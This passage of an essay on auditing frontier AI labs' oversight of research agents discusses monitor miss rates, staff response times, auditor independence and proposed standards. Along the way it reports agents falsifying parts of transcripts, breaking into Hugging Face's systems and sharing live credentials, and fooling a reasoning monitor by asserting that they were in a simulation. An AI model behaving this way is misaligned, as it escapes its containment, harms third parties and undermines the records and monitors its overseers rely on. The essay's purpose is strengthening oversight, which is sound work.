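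The auditor also needs records that the agents cannot alter. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately use. An auditor could check this claim by comparing those logs with records from the network.

Both companies have since written rules precise enough to audit. At OpenAI, the most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An auditor can check this by comparing the times of alerts and pauses. Anthropic's new monitor for tests blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside testers to check the isolation before every test, confirm that the task has a solution and tell the model which systems it may touch.

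Both companies could pass an audit against their own rules, although an automatic stop is much stricter than a half-hour limit. On 11 July, agents planted a file at Hugging Face and were sharing its live credentials with one another only 29 minutes later. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

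### What 300 successful tests prove

Suppose an auditor stages 300 violations, such as an agent trying to log in to an outside server, and the company's monitor catches all of them. The monitor might still miss some real violations.

If the monitor misses a share *p* of all violations, its chance of catching 300 in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With a miss rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and with a higher miss rate it is even lower. If the monitor catches all 300, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is no higher than about 1%. After any perfect score, the auditor can approximate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of tests.

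Suppose the company's agents commit 2,000 real violations in a year. If the monitor misses 1% of them, about 20 go unseen. The 1% is only an illustration, and the true miss rate may be far lower. The company sees only the violations it catches, so it has to estimate the total. If it caught 1,980 and the miss rate was 1%, it could infer that there had been about 2,000.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

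- The staged violations resemble the real ones and include the same mixture of easy and hard cases.
- Each test provides separate evidence. Ten near copies of one scenario may tell the auditor no more than one test would.
- The company did not adjust the monitor to the auditor's tests, and does not weaken it afterwards.
- The auditor correctly records what the monitor caught.

The result can change a great deal if an assumption is wrong:

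| Case | Miss rate | Unseen among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches all 300 | Up to 1% | Up to about 20 |
| The monitor catches all 3,000 in a larger test | Up to 0.1% | Up to about 2 |
| The 300 tests are really 30 scenarios, each repeated ten times | Up to 9.5% | Up to about 190 |
| Half the real violations are of a new kind, and the monitor misses 10% of those and 1% of the rest | 5.5% | About 110 |

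More tests give a lower limit, but they don't help if all of them leave out the same kind of violation. Anthropic found an example when it tried some of its new monitors on the summer's incidents. One type, which looks for reckless behaviour in a model's recorded reasoning, would have missed the break-in by Claude Mythos 5 because the model's repeated assertions that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor. An auditor whose staged agents openly described their attacks could have given this monitor a perfect score.

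Staff may fail to stop a violation even after the monitor catches it. If they failed to act on one in ten of the 1,980 violations the monitor caught, 198 would continue, in addition to the 20 it missed. In this example, better responses by staff would stop far more violations than a better monitor would. The auditor should therefore stage some violations without warning and measure how long staff take to stop them.

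### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Even if the auditor is satisfied that no more than 20 violations a year go unseen, that number alone is a poor measure of the danger, because violations of the same kind can differ in severity. For example, OpenAI's agents gained unintended access to several systems in July. The first page they reached, on 8 July, was a public list of software bugs, and opening it presumably hurt nobody. Three days later they were inside Hugging Face's live systems.

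An auditor can estimate how often each kind of access happens and what damage it might do. But no statistical method can determine how much risk OpenAI's tests should be allowed to impose on Hugging Face, which never agreed to any.

Company frameworks usually leave open what counts as safe enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model with high capability in a dangerous field. An auditor can check whether the right people judged the safeguards sufficient and whether they considered the evidence. But to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, the auditor must adopt the company's view or substitute its own.

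An auditor and a company can disagree about whether a model has crossed the company's own warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR, which had seen extensive internal data, thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Publishing that disagreement was useful, but it doesn't settle who should decide what the threshold means.

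A legislature, or a regulator acting under a statute, would have a better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable than an auditor or its client, because it answers to the people at risk. It could set specific rules without choosing an exact probability of harm. For example, it could forbid hacking tests on any machine with a possible route to the internet, or require companies to stop an escaped agent within five minutes. Auditors could then check those requirements as they check any other control. Much of the argument about acceptable risk would take place in public before the audit, instead of privately between the auditor and its client.

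Some risks would still fall outside any such rule, and somebody would have to judge them case by case. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give that job to private verifiers.

### How a clean opinion can mislead

If an auditor had approved OpenAI's monitoring on 30 June, they could have accurately reported that the monitoring tool had detected suspicious activity three days earlier and that staff had investigated it. The report would probably have reassured readers, but agents broke into Hugging Face 11 days later.

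Audit methods also become outdated within months. Before the summer, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed real and simulated features and had no permitted solution. It does so now, but the next incident may take another form. Anthropic's interpretation of its incidents changed quickly too. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than to model failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

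CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two outside groups found several weaknesses in the July version of the monitoring system and had not verified OpenAI's fixes. Models may also behave differently when tested, and Krywko cites research in which models changed their behavior based on who they inferred they were talking to.

Few people can do this work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Only three people carried out METR's investigation at OpenAI. They spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. The scope excluded OpenAI's own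 investigation and planned fixes.

METR took no payment for the investigation, but it says its work depends on good relationships with companies. It also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. METR acknowledges that these concerns affected some of its judgement calls while drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. Even an unpaid auditor can therefore have reasons to please the company it investigates.

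METR also assesses Anthropic. Because so few organisations do the most demanding work, a blind spot in METR's methods could affect the oversight of several developers.

Readers may also struggle to tell a deep review from a light one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Both facts appear at the top of the review, but a headline or a company's summary could easily omit them.

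Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and don't need approval, and those in the highest tier also get employee-like access. Anthropic could truthfully call all of them outside evaluators, so every audit report should state the evaluator's tier or its equivalent.

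### Where the standards stand

None of the likely sources yet gives auditors a complete standard. CAISI and its parent agency, NIST, cannot make developers follow the voluntary standards in CAISI's mandate. CAISI's tests can still be demanding. In a 2025 exercise, it found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's staff combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). But a test of one product could not show whether OpenAI controlled the agents it used in its own research.

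An auditor could not use a developer's security certificate from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to decide whether 20 unseen violations a year are too many.

Until the accord's signatories develop common standards, auditors will have to rely largely on the minimum standards that each company has promised to adopt by the end of January 2027. The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote after the summer are a reasonable starting point because they respond to known failures and contain details an auditor can check. But they also reflect each company's own view of how much interruption to its research is acceptable.

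### Ways to audit before standards exist

The quickest solution is to audit each company against its own safety framework. The document already exists, staff understand it, and an auditor can compare it with what the company does. This could expose many ordinary failures, such as a test environment that nobody monitors. To discourage companies from promising less, auditors should report any promise the company has weakened or dropped since the previous audit.

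An auditor could also report what it did and found without giving an overall opinion. Accountants call this an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The auditor might report that it staged 300 violations in 12 of the company's 40 test environments, that the monitor caught them all, that staff typically took 18 minutes to respond, and that the company refused access to two environments. Readers could see that 28 environments remained untested, which a clean opinion might leave out.

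Such a report is harder for directors and the public to interpret, and a company could agree only to procedures it expected to pass. Officials could prevent the second problem by choosing some of the procedures, much as the FDIC had a say in bank auditors' compliance checks until 1996.

Under graded assurance, such as the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, readers would know how much an auditor had relied on the company's honesty, but not whether 20 undetected violations a year are acceptable.

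An audit standards board would set rules for the auditors themselves. American accountants adopted some of their most basic rules after a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, where about $19 million of recorded inventory and customer debts was found in 1938 not to exist. The company's auditor, Price Waterhouse, had not watched anyone count the inventory or asked customers about the debts. The profession had not required either check, but it made both standard in 1939.

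A board for AI could draw similar lessons from the summer of 2026. It could require auditors to test isolation from the inside, include contractors' environments, and trace a sample of alerts to the people who handled them. It could also require them to explain how they chose their staged violations and to give each conclusion an expiry date.

The board could begin with audit methods while Congress or a regulator decided how much risk is acceptable. Finance divides the work similarly, with the PCAOB setting audit standards and bank supervisors setting limits on risk. The board would need to work quickly, perhaps by issuing interim rules that lapse after a year unless it renews them. It would also need members who don't work for developers or audit firms, because otherwise it might adopt existing industry practice as the standard.

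Government examiners could help build standards by comparing companies. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and it found three incidents of its own within a day. If OpenAI had been required to report what its staff saw on 26 May, officials could have asked every other developer to run the same search almost two months earlier. They could also have set one definition of an incident for all developers, so that the counts were comparable.

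However, comparisons can miss a weakness that companies share. OpenAI and Anthropic both monitored their hacking tests too little before July, so an examiner looking only for the worst performer might have passed both. Examiners therefore also need to run their own tests.

### Supervision before standards

Supporters of supervision, such as Wills, can argue that unsettled standards strengthen their case, because officials with discretion can act before anyone has written a rule. A supervisor who heard about the alert of 27 June could have told OpenAI to pause its hacking tests until it understood why agents were leaving each other messages. An auditor checking compliance with a framework might have found no violation to report, because few people would have thought to forbid such messages in advance.

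Critics can reply that discretion without standards is arbitrary. One official might tolerate 20 unseen violations a year while another might order a company to stop its tests. A court would struggle to review either decision if it rested only on the official's sense of what is safe.

This objection is much stronger against long restrictions than short ones. Pausing a test for a few days while staff investigate costs a company relatively little, so reasonable suspicion should be enough to justify it. An order that keeps a model off the market for months can cost billions of dollars, so it should normally be based on a limit that officials published beforehand.

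Officials could develop those limits as they go. They would publish each decision and the reasons for it, leaving out the company's secrets, and follow the same reasoning in later cases unless they explained the change. Auditors could then use the published decisions as criteria. But with only about five leading American developers, it might take years to build up enough decisions. Congress would still need to set a few limits itself, and it could sensibly start with how long a company has to stop an escaped agent.
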